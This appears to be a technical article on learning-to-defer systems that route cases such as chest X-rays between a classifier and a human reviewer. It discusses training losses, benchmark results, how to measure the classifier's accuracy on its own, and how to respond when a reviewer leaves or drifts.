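| α | True label | Other label | Total push apart | Deferral |
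|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.003 | +0.050 | 0.053 | −0.047 |
| 0.5 | −0.251 | +0.275 | 0.526 | −0.024 |
| 0 | −0.500 | +0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |

The second part of the gradient doesn't contain p_defer, so it doesn't shrink as the rejector becomes more certain. The classifier keeps learning from a deferred X-ray until it gets the label right. The second term also doesn't use the reviewer's answers, so a developer could apply it to labeled X-rays that the reviewer has never read.

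The added term also makes the loss no longer realizable-consistent. In the earlier example with two groups, the only error-free system had a line that fitted group B and guessed on group R, which the reviewer handled. Scaling up that system's scores brings L_RS close to zero, but it also makes the classifier extremely confident in its wrong answers on R, so the cross-entropy on those cases grows without limit. For any α below 1, minimizing the loss can therefore lead to a compromise line that makes some system errors. The term protects the classifier through this compromise, which may remove much of the benefit of joint training when the model is very small.

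Because the guarantee no longer holds, Mozannar and colleagues defer when g_defer minus the highest label score is at least τ, rather than whenever g_defer is the highest score. They choose the τ that gives the highest system accuracy on validation data.

The ambiguous shadow from earlier shows why a threshold is needed. It means pneumonia 60% of the time, and the radiologist is right about it 65% of the time. Trained with L_RS alone, the classifier answered "harmless". At α = 0.5, minimizing the new loss gives about 0.44 to pneumonia, 0.335 to harmless and 0.225 to deferring. The classifier now answers correctly, but under the old rule the system wouldn't defer these X-rays, even though the radiologist is more accurate on them. It defers them only if τ is below about −0.67. The same τ applies to every case, so it can't be adjusted separately for each kind of X-ray.

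In this example, the labels are in the right order for any α below about 0.88. When two labels are nearly tied, the order can still be wrong at a much lower α, so the added term reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

#### Choosing α

Mozannar and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 and tracked system accuracy, the human's accuracy on deferred cases, the classifier's accuracy on kept cases, and coverage. At small values of α, the system behaved like *selective prediction*, which defers whenever the classifier's confidence is low, regardless of who takes the case. The human's accuracy on deferred cases was lowest at these values. As α approached 1, the system adapted better to the human.

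The formula explains the lower end of the range, since at α = 0 the loss doesn't contain g_defer and the rejector learns nothing about the reviewer. The classifier is then an ordinary one. At α = 1, nothing in the loss protects its accuracy on deferred cases. The study didn't measure standalone accuracy, so it doesn't show how that accuracy changes between these two values.

α has nearly opposite effects in L_CE^α and L_RS^α. In L_CE^α, lowering it from 1 to 0 removes label training on cases the reviewer gets right, but in L_RS^α it adds that training. A developer who reuses a setting of 0.1 from L_RS^α in L_CE^α could go from strong protection to almost none. Mozannar and colleagues name the parameter lambda in their published code for L_RS^α, which may add to the confusion.

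They chose α by system accuracy on validation data, as with L_CE^α, and chose which training epoch to keep the same way. A hospital that might lose its radiologist could instead first limit the standalone gap to, say, one point, and then choose the most accurate system among the settings and epochs that meet that limit.

### What staged training costs in system accuracy

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues also ran a broad comparison of joint and staged methods, using the networks of that time. The first two columns of results below come from plain classifiers, with deferral by selective prediction or CompareConfidence. The other two come from joint training, with α tuned in both losses. All figures are system accuracy in percent, and the ImageNet-16H row averages four levels of image noise.

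| Task | Selective prediction | CompareConfidence | L_CE^α | L_RS^α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated reviewer | 74.7 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
| Hate speech | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet-16H | 83.8 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| X-rays: collapsed lung | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| X-rays: airspace opacity | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

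In the first row, joint training with L_RS^α beat CompareConfidence by 17.4 points. The classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers, and the simulated reviewer knew five of the ten classes. Selective prediction trains its classifier the same way as CompareConfidence but scored 12.6 points higher than CompareConfidence. Most of the 17.4-point gap therefore seems to come from CompareConfidence's poor deferral rule, perhaps because of overconfidence, and not from its classifier's lack of specialization.

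With real human answers, the differences were much smaller. Over the nine real tasks (counting each noise level separately), CompareConfidence averaged 0.3 points less than L_RS^α and 0.8 points more than L_CE^α. Selective prediction, which does not account for the reviewer's strengths, was within 0.1 points of L_RS^α. Some of the test sets were small. ImageNet-16H has about 1,200 images and a fifth of them were in the test set, so one point on a single noise level is two or three images.

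These results suggest that a hospital fine-tuning a pretrained network may lose very little by keeping a plain classifier, though they don't show that joint training is useless. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying CompareConfidence first. They also recommend L_RS^α in general for maximizing accuracy, and found it strongest when model resources are limited.

The benchmark also included two chest X-ray conditions on which no method produced a team more accurate than the human. On both, the system trained with L_RS^α deferred to the human. The system's accuracy on these conditions therefore doesn't measure its classifier's accuracy, and a hospital using the system would depend entirely on its radiologist.

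The comparison by Montreuil and colleagues is the most useful of the newer ones here because it includes a plain classifier. They tested their loss, which has separate outputs for labels and reviewers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10H and a set of forest-cover records. It was the only method whose system beat the plain classifier on all three datasets. If the reviewer outputs share no layers with the label outputs, minimizing this loss amounts to staged training, because the classifier and the reviewer models are fitted separately. The results are therefore some evidence that separating the two tasks can improve system accuracy as well as protect the classifier, at least with several reviewers.

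### Keeping a plain classifier in reserve

Sometimes a specialized classifier does give a clearly better system. A developer can then train a plain classifier as well and use it when the reviewer is away. Leitão and colleagues, who raised the problem of absent analysts, propose staged training instead of a second model. The procedure would be:

1. Train a plain classifier on every labeled case and save it.
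2. Train the joint system separately, choosing its settings by system accuracy.
3. While the reviewer is available, use the joint system.
4. When she is not, send the cases she would have taken to the plain classifier.

In the hypothetical hospital, if the radiologist were unavailable, the specialized classifier would be 77% accurate on its own and the plain classifier 91%. If the rejector still divides the X-rays between the two classifiers, the specialized one correctly classifies 570 of the X-rays that are kept and the plain one correctly classifies 350 of those that are deferred, for an overall accuracy of 92%.

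The combination is better than the plain classifier only if the joint classifier is stronger on kept cases. With the underfitted classifier from the same example, splitting the X-rays between the two would give 520 + 350 = 870 correct, or 87%, and the hospital should use the plain classifier for everything. The hospital needs only labeled held-out cases to decide this in advance.

A reserve classifier doesn't reduce system accuracy while the reviewer is present, but the hospital has to train, validate and update two models. The reserve can also become outdated without anyone noticing, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner. The hospital can catch this by running the reserve in the background on every X-ray and checking a sample of its answers against reliable labels.

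The second model can add very little computation if both classifiers use the same frozen pretrained network. A final layer that turns 1,024 features into scores for two labels has only about 2,000 weights. But the plain classifier's final layer must use the original pretrained features. If joint training has changed the network, its features may have lost information about the deferred cases that a new final layer can't restore.

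The hospital could also show the reserve classifier's answer to the radiologist as a second opinion on deferred X-rays. Mozannar and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on such advice when it was wrong, and give this as a reason for letting either the human or the classifier decide alone. The radiologist's accuracy with the advice may therefore differ from her accuracy in the training records, so the hospital would need to collect new answers from her and refit the rejector.

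## Measuring dependence on a reviewer before deployment

A hospital can find out before deployment how much of its system's accuracy depends on the radiologist. It needs held-out cases with reliable labels and her answers to them. The test has five steps:

1. Switch deferral off and score the classifier on every held-out case.
2. Split that score into kept and deferred cases.
3. Train a plain classifier and score it on the same two groups.
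4. Replace the radiologist's answers with those of simulated weaker reviewers, and score the system with its existing rejector.
5. Refit the rejector to each simulated reviewer and score the system again.

An ordinary evaluation leaves most of this out because it scores the system with the original reviewer. Mou and colleagues point out that the standard formulation also assumes her abilities don't change.

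### Switching deferral off

Mozannar and Sontag define classifier performance as what one would measure "as if the system never deferred". For a network with a deferral score, this means taking the highest-scoring label on every case. The system's ordinary prediction function may instead return a placeholder on deferred cases, such as the label 1 that Charusaie and colleagues fill in. If it does, all deferred cases will have the same predicted label, which a quick count will show.

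The next step is to split the results into kept and deferred cases, using the rejector at the threshold the hospital plans to use. In an invented example, the rejector keeps 6,000 of the hospital's 10,000 held-out X-rays and defers the other 4,000. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| | Kept cases | Deferred cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with the reviewer | 5,760 (96%) | 3,800 (95%) | 95.6% |
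| Same classifier, deferral off | 5,760 (96%) | 2,200 (55%) | 79.6% |
| Plain classifier alone | 5,640 (94%) | 3,000 (75%) | 86.4% |

If the radiologist left, accuracy would fall by 16.0 points, from 95.6% to 79.6%. A plain classifier, trained without her, would be 86.4% accurate, so 6.8 of those points are the standalone gap. The other 9.2 points are what she added beyond a plain classifier, and they would be lost even if the classifier had been trained without her.

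The standalone gap combines a small gain on kept cases with a large loss on deferred ones:

0.6 × (94 − 96) + 0.4 × (75 − 55) = −1.2 + 8.0 = 6.8

This is the pattern of specialization. With an underfitted classifier, both terms would usually be positive.

The same figures roughly show whether joint training was worthwhile. With the same split of cases between it and the radiologist, the plain classifier would reach 94.4%. Joint training therefore gains 1.2 points when she is there and loses 6.8 when she is away, so its average accuracy is higher only if she is away less than 15% of the time. The real advantage of joint training may be smaller, since a rejector fitted to the plain classifier could do better than 94.4%.

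### Why the test needs a plain classifier

The trained classifier scores 55% on deferred cases and 96% on kept ones, but this gap doesn't prove that training with a reviewer did any harm, because the deferred cases may be harder. Rejectors tend to defer cases on which the classifier has low confidence, and most classifiers would do worse on those. If the plain classifier also scored 55% on them, the trained classifier would be the better of the two.

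This effect can be large. In a CIFAR-100 experiment by Mozannar and Sontag, one baseline paired a plain classifier with a simulated reviewer who was 94% accurate on every class. The classifier handled 63.32% of the images and was right on 94.97% of those. They report that a plain network of this kind scored 79.28% on all the images, which implies about 52% on the deferred ones. The 95% and 52% are close to the 96% and 55% in the invented example, but no reviewer had influenced this classifier's training, so its standalone gap was zero by definition.

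The plain classifier should have the same architecture, labels, number of training passes and amount of tuning as the deferral system's classifier. The hospital should keep the version of the plain classifier whose own validation accuracy is highest. It should score both classifiers on the split made by the deferral system's rejector, because a second rejector would defer a different set of cases.

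Mozannar and Sontag suggest a shortcut for choosing α in L_CE^α, which is to train on most of the data first, then fine-tune on the rest once for each value of α. They say that ordinary cross-entropy may work better than the deferral loss in the first stage. A team that follows this advice will have something close to a plain classifier after the first stage, and can save it and compare it with the final model with almost no extra computation. The comparison may slightly understate the loss in standalone accuracy, because the saved model has seen less data than a full plain classifier would have.

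### Simulating weaker reviewers

Mozannar and Sontag trained a new system for each simulated reviewer in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so their results measure how well training adapts to a known reviewer. To measure a trained classifier's dependence on its reviewer, the hospital has to change the reviewer without retraining the classifier.

A simple way to simulate a less accurate reviewer is to corrupt the radiologist's recorded answers. To lower her accuracy on deferred cases from 95% to 70%, the hospital keeps each correct answer with a probability of 70/95, or about 74%, and changes the remaining correct answers to wrong ones. This spreads the new errors evenly, but a real replacement will probably have particular weaknesses, so the hospital should also try simulated reviewers whose errors are concentrated in one kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag did something similar with tweets. One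 of their simulated reviewers was 90% accurate on tweets in African-American English and 75% accurate on the others, and another had these figures reversed. If a second radiologist has already read the same X-rays, her answers are better than either kind of simulation.

In the example, a replacement radiologist who scores 70% on the 4,000 deferred X-rays gets 2,800 of them right. With the old rejector, the trained system's accuracy is 85.6%, lower than the 86.4% the plain classifier gets with no reviewer. The trained system does better than the plain classifier only if the replacement is right on more than 72% of the deferred cases.

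The next table adds a refitted rejector, which for simplicity can only defer all 4,000 cases or keep all 10,000. The right-hand columns show a plain classifier with the same reviewer.

| Reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases | Trained, old rejector | Trained, refitted | Plain, old rejector | Plain, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 85% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
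| 70% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 86.4% |

Refitting the rejector helps the plain system once the replacement reviewer's accuracy drops below 75%, but it helps the trained system only below 55%. If refitting restores most of the lost accuracy, the main fault was in the routing. If it restores little, the classifier is probably too weak on the cases it would have to take over.

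A real rejector decides case by case, so refitting may help more than the table suggests. Suppose the trained classifier is 80% accurate on 1,500 of the deferred X-rays and 40% accurate on the other 2,500, which still averages 55%. With a replacement who is 70% accurate on both kinds, a refitted rejector could keep the 1,500 and raise system accuracy from 85.6% to 87.1%. The average for all deferred cases doesn't show whether such a group exists, so the hospital has to measure this. Refitting also requires the simulated reviewer's answers to the kept cases, and the hospital should use different cases for fitting the rejector and for scoring.

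These measurements are worth repeating for each group of patients, because a change of reviewer can make a system more or less fair even if the classifier stays the same. In the experiment on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. A plain classifier alone had a difference of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. The difference rose to about 0.45 when they paired a plain classifier with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, and fell to about 0.15 with the reviewer who was less accurate on the other tweets.

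### How many cases the test needs

The scores come from a sample of cases, so they have a margin of error. For the trained classifier's 79.6% on 10,000 X-rays, the 95% margin is about 0.8 points either way.

The margin on the standalone gap depends on how often the two classifiers differ in whether they are right. Let b be the number of cases that only the plain classifier gets right, c the number that only the trained one gets right, and n the total. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

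√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 1,140 and c is 460, the gap is 6.8 points with a 95% margin of 0.8. With only 500 X-rays in the same proportions, the margin is about 3.5 points, so the true gap could be from 3 to 10 points. A hospital would need about 6,000 X-rays to measure the gap to within one point.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but hospitals often have several X-rays of the same patient. Mozannar and Sontag used the CheXpert collection, which has over 224,000 images from 65,240 patients, and put no patient in both the training and test data. A hospital should do the same, and should estimate the margin by resampling whole patients instead of single images.

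Training adds another source of variation, because a second run on the same data can produce a different classifier and a different split of cases between classifier and expert. On photographs with real human annotations, Mozannar and Sontag repeated their experiment with ten random divisions of the data. One baseline's coverage varied by about 6 points between repetitions, while its system accuracy varied by only 0.4. Systems with similar accuracy can therefore defer quite different numbers of cases. It is safer to train several pairs of classifiers, calculate the gap within each pair and average the gaps. Mozannar and colleagues used five repetitions for each method in their benchmark.

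### Labels independent of the reviewer

The test also needs labels that don't come from the reviewer. Software produced most of the CheXpert labels from the text of radiology reports. This wasn't a problem in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, because they simulated the reviewer. But a hospital that labeled its own archive this way would be grading its radiologist against her own reports, so she would score close to 100% however accurate she really was. The hospital would also count a classifier as correct when it repeated her mistakes.

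A consensus label has a milder version of the problem if she contributed to it. Suppose she and two other radiologists each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. She would agree with the majority of the three 84% of the time, but with the majority of three other equally good radiologists only 74% of the time. Her true accuracy is 80% in both cases, and the 10-point difference comes entirely from whether she was on the panel.

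Mozannar and colleagues use both kinds of data in their benchmark. For photographs and predictions of reoffending, the human answers are separate from the labels. For hate speech and chest X-rays, the label is a consensus of several annotators and the "human" answer is one of their annotations, picked at random for each case. These answers come from a mixture of people, so the benchmark can't measure dependence on any one of them.

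Bad labels mainly distort the estimate of what the reviewer adds, which was 9.2 points in the example. They affect the standalone gap less, because both classifiers are scored on the same labels, but the gap is still unreliable if the labels on deferred cases are the reviewer's own. A hospital that draws its test cases from a system already in use runs this risk, because the reviewer's answer may be the only one on record for the cases she took. The hospital would then need a panel or later medical tests to label a random sample of those cases.

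### Why the usual figures miss the gap

Many papers report the classifier's accuracy only on the cases it keeps. In the example, that accuracy is 96% for the classifier trained to defer and 94% for the plain one, so the classifier with the worse standalone accuracy looks better.

Comparisons between systems are even less reliable, because each system keeps a different set of cases. When Mozannar and Sontag trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the classifier trained with L_CE was right on 62.84% of the images it kept, and a plain classifier was right on 50.31% of those it kept. But the first system kept 25.7% of the images and the second kept 69.32%, and they attribute the higher accuracy to the lower coverage. In their detailed results for tweets, one column lists 95.60% for the classifier trained with L_CE and 88.26% for a plain classifier working alone. The first figure covers only kept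 tweets and the second covers all tweets, so the 7-point difference doesn't show which classifier is better.

A curve of system accuracy against coverage is more informative, since its value at full coverage is the standalone accuracy. But readers usually compare the highest points of such curves, and in the example the curve passes through 95.6% at 60% coverage before dropping to 79.6% at full coverage. Readers who do check the value at full coverage still need a plain classifier's curve for comparison. Some papers instead limit the share of cases the system may defer. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) plots accuracy against this limit, or "budget". Such a plot gives standalone accuracy only at a budget of zero.

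The points on a curve may also belong to different models. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares ways of deferring eye images in glaucoma screening. The researchers trained ten models for each learned method, each with a different deferral cost, to cover the full range of deferral rates. They then compared how well the methods detect glaucoma using one model per method that deferred no images and so had learned to classify all of them itself. A model that had learned to defer 40% of the images might do much worse with deferral switched off.

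### What published studies report

Few studies report the classifier's accuracy with deferral off, and even fewer compare it with a plain classifier.

| Study | What it reports | Does this give the standalone gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Accuracy at different deferral rates, with a plain classifier for comparison | Only if the curve reaches zero deferral |
| Mozannar and Sontag | System accuracy, coverage and accuracy on kept cases | No, apart from a rough figure for a rival method |
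| Wilder and colleagues | Errors of jointly and separately trained models on some classes or regions | In part |
| Charusaie and colleagues | System error of joint and staged training | No |
| *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* | System accuracy at different budgets | Only with a budget of zero and a plain classifier |
| Mozannar and colleagues | System accuracy, and curves that include plain classifiers | Only by eye, where the curves reach full coverage |
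| *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* | Accuracy of models that deferred nothing | No |
| *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* | Accuracy at every deferral rate | The base model is fixed, so adding deferral creates no gap |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Classifier and system accuracy as reviewers are added | No, because there is no plain classifier |
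| Montreuil and colleagues | Accuracy on all test images, with a plain classifier for comparison | Yes |

The rough figure from Mozannar and Sontag is the shortfall of about 4 points under the mixture loss. Early stopping may explain this shortfall, and it is measured by comparing results on validation images with results on test images. They give no such figure for L_CE, the loss they recommend.

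Montreuil and colleagues come closest to the full comparison, but they designed their experiments to study several reviewers at once. For the simplest case, a single reviewer and no penalty for deferring, there seems to be no published measurement of the standalone gap against a plain classifier, split into kept and deferred cases. Researchers could often add one with little extra work, since many experiments already include a plain classifier as a baseline.

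## What to do when the reviewer leaves, changes or is unavailable

Leitão and colleagues warn that a jointly trained system will perform much worse if its fraud analysts become unavailable. They argue this without testing it experimentally, and how far it applies depends partly on the training loss.

The harm also depends on the share of cases the classifier defers. In the example, analysts review about 5% of purchases, so getting all of those wrong can lower overall accuracy by at most 5 points. But these are the most difficult purchases and may include much of the fraud. Accuracy could fall much further at a hospital that defers 40% of its X-rays.

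### Routing faults and classifier faults

After a radiologist leaves, the system can have two faults. In a *routing fault*, the rejector still sends X-rays to people as if the old radiologist were reading them. In a *classifier fault*, the classifier can't accurately classify the X-rays that now come back to it.

Refitting the rejector fixes only the routing fault. It changes whether the system uses the classifier or the reviewer, but it doesn't make either more accurate. Suppose that on X-rays like x the classifier is right with probability b(x) and the current reviewer with probability a(x). A rejector whose only input is x can do no better than choose the more accurate one, so the system's accuracy on those X-rays is at most the larger of a(x) and b(x).

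In an invented example, the old radiologist read one kind of X-ray correctly 90% of the time and her replacement manages 60%. The specialized classifier is right on 50% of them, and a retrained one would be right on 80%. The system's accuracy on these X-rays is then:

| | Old rejector | Refitted rejector |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized classifier | 60% | 60% |
| Retrained classifier | 60% | 80% |

Retraining helps here only if it includes both the rejector and the classifier. If only the rejector is refitted, it still sends the X-rays to the replacement reviewer, because the specialized classifier is even less accurate than the replacement. Retraining only the classifier makes no difference as long as the old rejector keeps deferring the X-rays.

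If nobody replaces the radiologist, there is no routing decision left to make, and only a better classifier can help.

Engineers who refit the rejector should freeze the label scores. If they instead continue joint training with the replacement's answers, the classifier may adapt to the replacement, and the hospital will have the same problem when he leaves.

### Following a reviewer whose accuracy drifts

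Several recent methods change the routing automatically. Mou and colleagues designed theirs for a known reviewer who gets better or worse during a session. They train with L_CE at α = 1, summed over a sequence of cases, and let the deferral score vary over the sequence in one of two ways:

- The *per-step* version has a separate deferral score for each position, such as the 30th image of the session.
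- The *recurrent* version uses a network with a memory, which receives the features of each image and whether the reviewer was right on the previous one.

During training, the recurrent network receives the reviewer's result on every case. In use, it receives a result only when the system defers a case and someone later verifies her answer, so it reuses the last known result until a new one arrives.

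The CIFAR-10 experiments used simulated reviewers with the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about the first 120 of 200 images and then got much worse. Annotator 1004 had a brief lapse, and annotator 54 declined in the second half before partly recovering. Such large changes were rare. Only 18 of 2,571 annotators became more than 10 points less accurate from the first half of the session to the second. The table shows system accuracy.

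| Rejector | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no information about time | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| Per-step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent, without the reviewer's results | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

In the last row, withholding the annotator's recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from learning the annotator's usual curve during training. A replacement would have a different curve, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work with a new annotator.

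The simulated reviewers' accuracy depended only on the position in the sequence, but real people also find some images harder than others. Mou and colleagues therefore replayed each annotator's 200 real answers. The recurrent version beat the standard system by 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0) and by 1.8 points for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3). The 0.8-point gain for annotator 54 could be due to chance.

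They also tested changes that were not in the training data. When they lowered the reviewer's accuracy by 15 points for five images in a row, the recurrent version's advantage during the drop shrank from 3.3 points to 2.4 for annotator 454, from 2.2 to 0.7 for annotator 1004, and from 0.9 to 0.2 for annotator 54. The reviewer's recent results were more useful here, accounting for 0.2 to 0.6 points of system accuracy.

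In another test, the systems ran for ten images past the length of the training sequences. When annotator 54 performed 10 points worse than at the end of training, the recurrent version scored 1.6 points below the standard system. The per-step version, which reused its last deferral score, outscored the standard system in every such test.

The chest X-ray experiment simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the accuracy curve from a study of residents' reports, but exaggerated it so that her accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They measured AUROC, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to one without it. Averaged over 14 findings, AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837 with the per-step version and to 0.836 with the recurrent one. With a second curve, based on emergency-department work,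 it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively.

The gains were largest on findings where the classifier alone was weak. For one of these, an enlarged outline of the heart and central chest, AUROC rose from 0.680 to 0.767. The adaptive systems did better on such findings by using the radiologist more when she was most accurate. This uses her time well but doesn't improve the classifier, which would be just as weak on those findings if she left.

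Mou and colleagues assume that the task itself doesn't change. They mention the classifier's standalone accuracy only in passing, about 88% on hate speech, and don't compare it with the accuracy of one trained without deferral. They could easily have made that comparison for the X-rays, because they first trained a classifier without deferral and fine-tuned every system from it.

Anyone who reuses the recurrent design should check how it computes the label scores. In the main description, the network's memory produces both the label scores and the deferral score, so the reviewer's recent record could influence the diagnosis. The version in an appendix computes the label scores directly from the image features. That version is safer for a classifier that may have to run without a reviewer, because it doesn't need a reviewer's record as an input.

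### Reviewers who come and go

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, treat absence as a normal part of operation. For each case, their system receives a list of available reviewers and either assigns a label or defers to one of them, so nobody has to refit the rejector when a reviewer is absent.

The system continues to train while in use, but it receives feedback only on the choice it made. If it predicts a wrong label, it isn't given the right one. If it defers, it learns whether the reviewer was correct but not how the classifier would have done. It sometimes picks an option at random to get some information about the alternatives.

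This affects how well the classifier learns the deferred cases. Suppose there are four labels and three available reviewers, and the system picks at random among these seven options 10% of the time. On a case it would normally defer, it tries the true label with a probability of 0.1/7, or about 1.4%. When it does, the training step multiplies the example's weight by 70 to make up for its rarity. On average the label gets the weight it would have had with full information, but learning is noisy because it relies on a few very heavily weighted examples.

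Random labels may be tolerable for sorting news articles, but a hospital can't use them as diagnoses. It could instead run the classifier in the background on deferred X-rays and score its answers whenever a reliable label becomes available.

Dang and colleagues prove that, for linear models and under further assumptions, the total excess loss after T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average excess per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. But the excess is relative to the best fixed deferral strategy, which may itself use reviewers heavily, so the theorem doesn't limit how inaccurate the classifier can be alone.

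In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated reviewers, who each knew two categories and guessed on the others. Each reviewer's chance of being available started at 70% and drifted during the run. The categories each one knew also changed. The system's accuracy rose over the run, and the reviewers were usually right on the articles they received. In a separate simulation with artificial data, accuracy was slightly lower when availability drifted than when all the reviewers were always available.

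The reported results include system accuracy, the reviewers' accuracy on the cases they received and the share of cases sent to each reviewer, but not the classifier's accuracy on its own. One experiment, on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs with reviewers who were always available, gives some idea of how dependent such a system can become. The learned system was 65.2% accurate, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that deferred at random whenever its classifier had less than 50% confidence. But the learned system sent about 95% of the images to reviewers whose average accuracy was about 44%.

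These figures imply that the learned system was right on roughly one in seven of the few images it labeled itself. The baseline kept 45% of the images and was right on about 88% of them. The estimate for the learned system is rough because it comes from averages over five runs and some of the system's labels were probably random choices. Even so, it suggests that a method can route cases well among the available reviewers but leave a classifier that performs poorly without them.

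### Reviewers the system has never seen

A new reviewer has no record for the rejector to use. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, assume that the newcomer resembles other people who do the same job. They train on answers from many reviewers and give the rejector a summary of the reviewer on duty as a second input. The summary comes from a *context set*, a few labeled cases that this reviewer has answered. They suggest that a radiologist could supply these answers by reading some old X-rays before her shift.

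Two ways of using the context set have been tested. One starts with a system trained for the average reviewer and fine-tunes it on the new reviewer's answers. The other passes the context set through a network that produces a summary of the reviewer, with no further training. A refined version of this second method gives more weight to cases in the context set that resemble the current one, so a reviewer who is mediocre overall can still receive the kind of case she is good at.

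The experiments used CIFAR-10, traffic signs and photographs of skin lesions. Ten simulated reviewers took part in training, and five new ones replaced half of them for the test. Each reviewer was perfect on one class (five for traffic signs) and less reliable on the rest. The context sets had 50 images, or 140 for skin lesions. When the reviewers had very different strengths, the adaptive systems were clearly more accurate than one trained for the average reviewer. The advantage narrowed as the reviewers became more alike.

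Fifty cases may be too few to assess real radiologists, who often differ in subtler ways than being "perfect on one class". If a newcomer reads 40 of 50 X-rays correctly, the 95% margin on her accuracy is about plus or minus 11 points, so the hospital can't tell whether she is right 75% or 85% of the time. Splitting the 50 into several kinds of X-ray makes each estimate less precise. A system trained on data from many similar radiologists can partly make up for the small sample, but the newcomer may not be typical.

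In this paper's theory, the best classifier is also the same for every reviewer. The main results are system accuracy and the reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases, not standalone accuracy. For CIFAR-10 and skin lesions, training started from a network already trained as a plain classifier, which may have helped preserve its accuracy.

Standalone accuracy matters most when a new reviewer has no context set. In that case, the version with the summary network kept nearly 99% of cases. Tailor and colleagues argue that "not deferring is a safe decision" when nothing is known about the reviewer, but this is true only if the classifier can handle the cases it would otherwise have deferred. A specialized classifier could be the least suitable decision-maker for those cases. At 99% coverage, system accuracy is almost the same as standalone accuracy, so this test would be a convenient place to report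 standalone accuracy.

Fine-tuning the whole network on 50 cases could change its labels as well as its routing. Tailor and colleagues also tried a method that simulates fine-tuning during training, but found it hard to balance the performance of the classifier and the rejector. To adapt only the routing, a hospital should update only the deferral score.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of reviewer answers that this approach needs. It uses a few real answers from each reviewer to generate synthetic ones for other cases, and reports results close to those from training on complete answers, including with unseen reviewers. The synthetic answers can help a rejector estimate what a reviewer would say, but they don't provide the true labels that a classifier needs.

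### A response in five steps

None of these papers tests a complete response to losing a reviewer. The difference between routing faults and classifier faults suggests the following order:

1. Hold the cases that the old rejector would have deferred, or send them to another qualified reviewer.
2. For cases that can't wait, use a fallback classifier if the hospital has one that has done well on this kind of case.
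3. Collect labels for a random sample of these cases from a source independent of the departed reviewer.
4. Retrain the classifier if the sample shows that it is weak, and then fit the rejector to the new reviewer.
5. Repeat the tests from before deployment.

The old rejector's routing is out of date, but the rejector is still useful in the first step for identifying X-rays that the classifier may never have learned to read. The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute, because a specialized classifier can be confident and wrong on those X-rays. The hospital can let the system keep handling the kinds of X-rays it didn't defer to the reviewer, since her departure doesn't change the classifier's accuracy on them.

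Holding cases works for short absences and images that aren't urgent. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day and defers 40% of them to a radiologist will have 400 waiting after she has been away for five days. If she can read 20 extra a day when she returns, she will need 20 days to clear them.

Sending the absent reviewer's cases to colleagues is faster, but colleagues have limited time. Leitão et al. point out that standard deferral methods choose the best person for each case without considering how many cases that person can take. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, such a system gives her all the work. They suggest giving her the cases the others are most likely to get wrong. A hospital that is short a radiologist should test each colleague on some labeled X-rays of the kind he will be reading, then divide the extra X-rays in the same way.

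If there is no fallback classifier, urgent X-rays need a human reader, even if the hospital has to find one elsewhere. The hospital should use the existing classifier alone on them only if tests have already shown that it is accurate on that kind of X-ray.

### Finding labels for the deferred cases

A hospital that wants to retrain will find that its records since deployment have gaps in the wrong places:

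| What the records contain | Kept cases | Deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer | Yes | Only if the system saved it |
| Reviewer's answer | No | Yes |
| Independent label | Only if a later test or outcome provides one | Only if a later test or outcome provides one |

Joint training normally needs a true label and a reviewer's answer for every case, but a deferral system gets the reviewer's answers only for the cases it defers. Leitão and colleagues therefore conclude that the system can't be updated with the data it produces. Mozannar and Sontag's method of predicting the missing answers doesn't solve this, because the rejector selected the cases the reviewer saw. If those were difficult X-rays, her record on them may be little help in predicting how she would have read the easy ones.

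Later outcomes fill only some of the gaps. Leitão and colleagues describe the problem of *selective labels*, in which a decision determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. A bank discovers that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. Similarly, a hospital may order a confirming scan only for patients whose X-rays looked suspicious, so it seldom learns about the pneumonias its radiologist missed.

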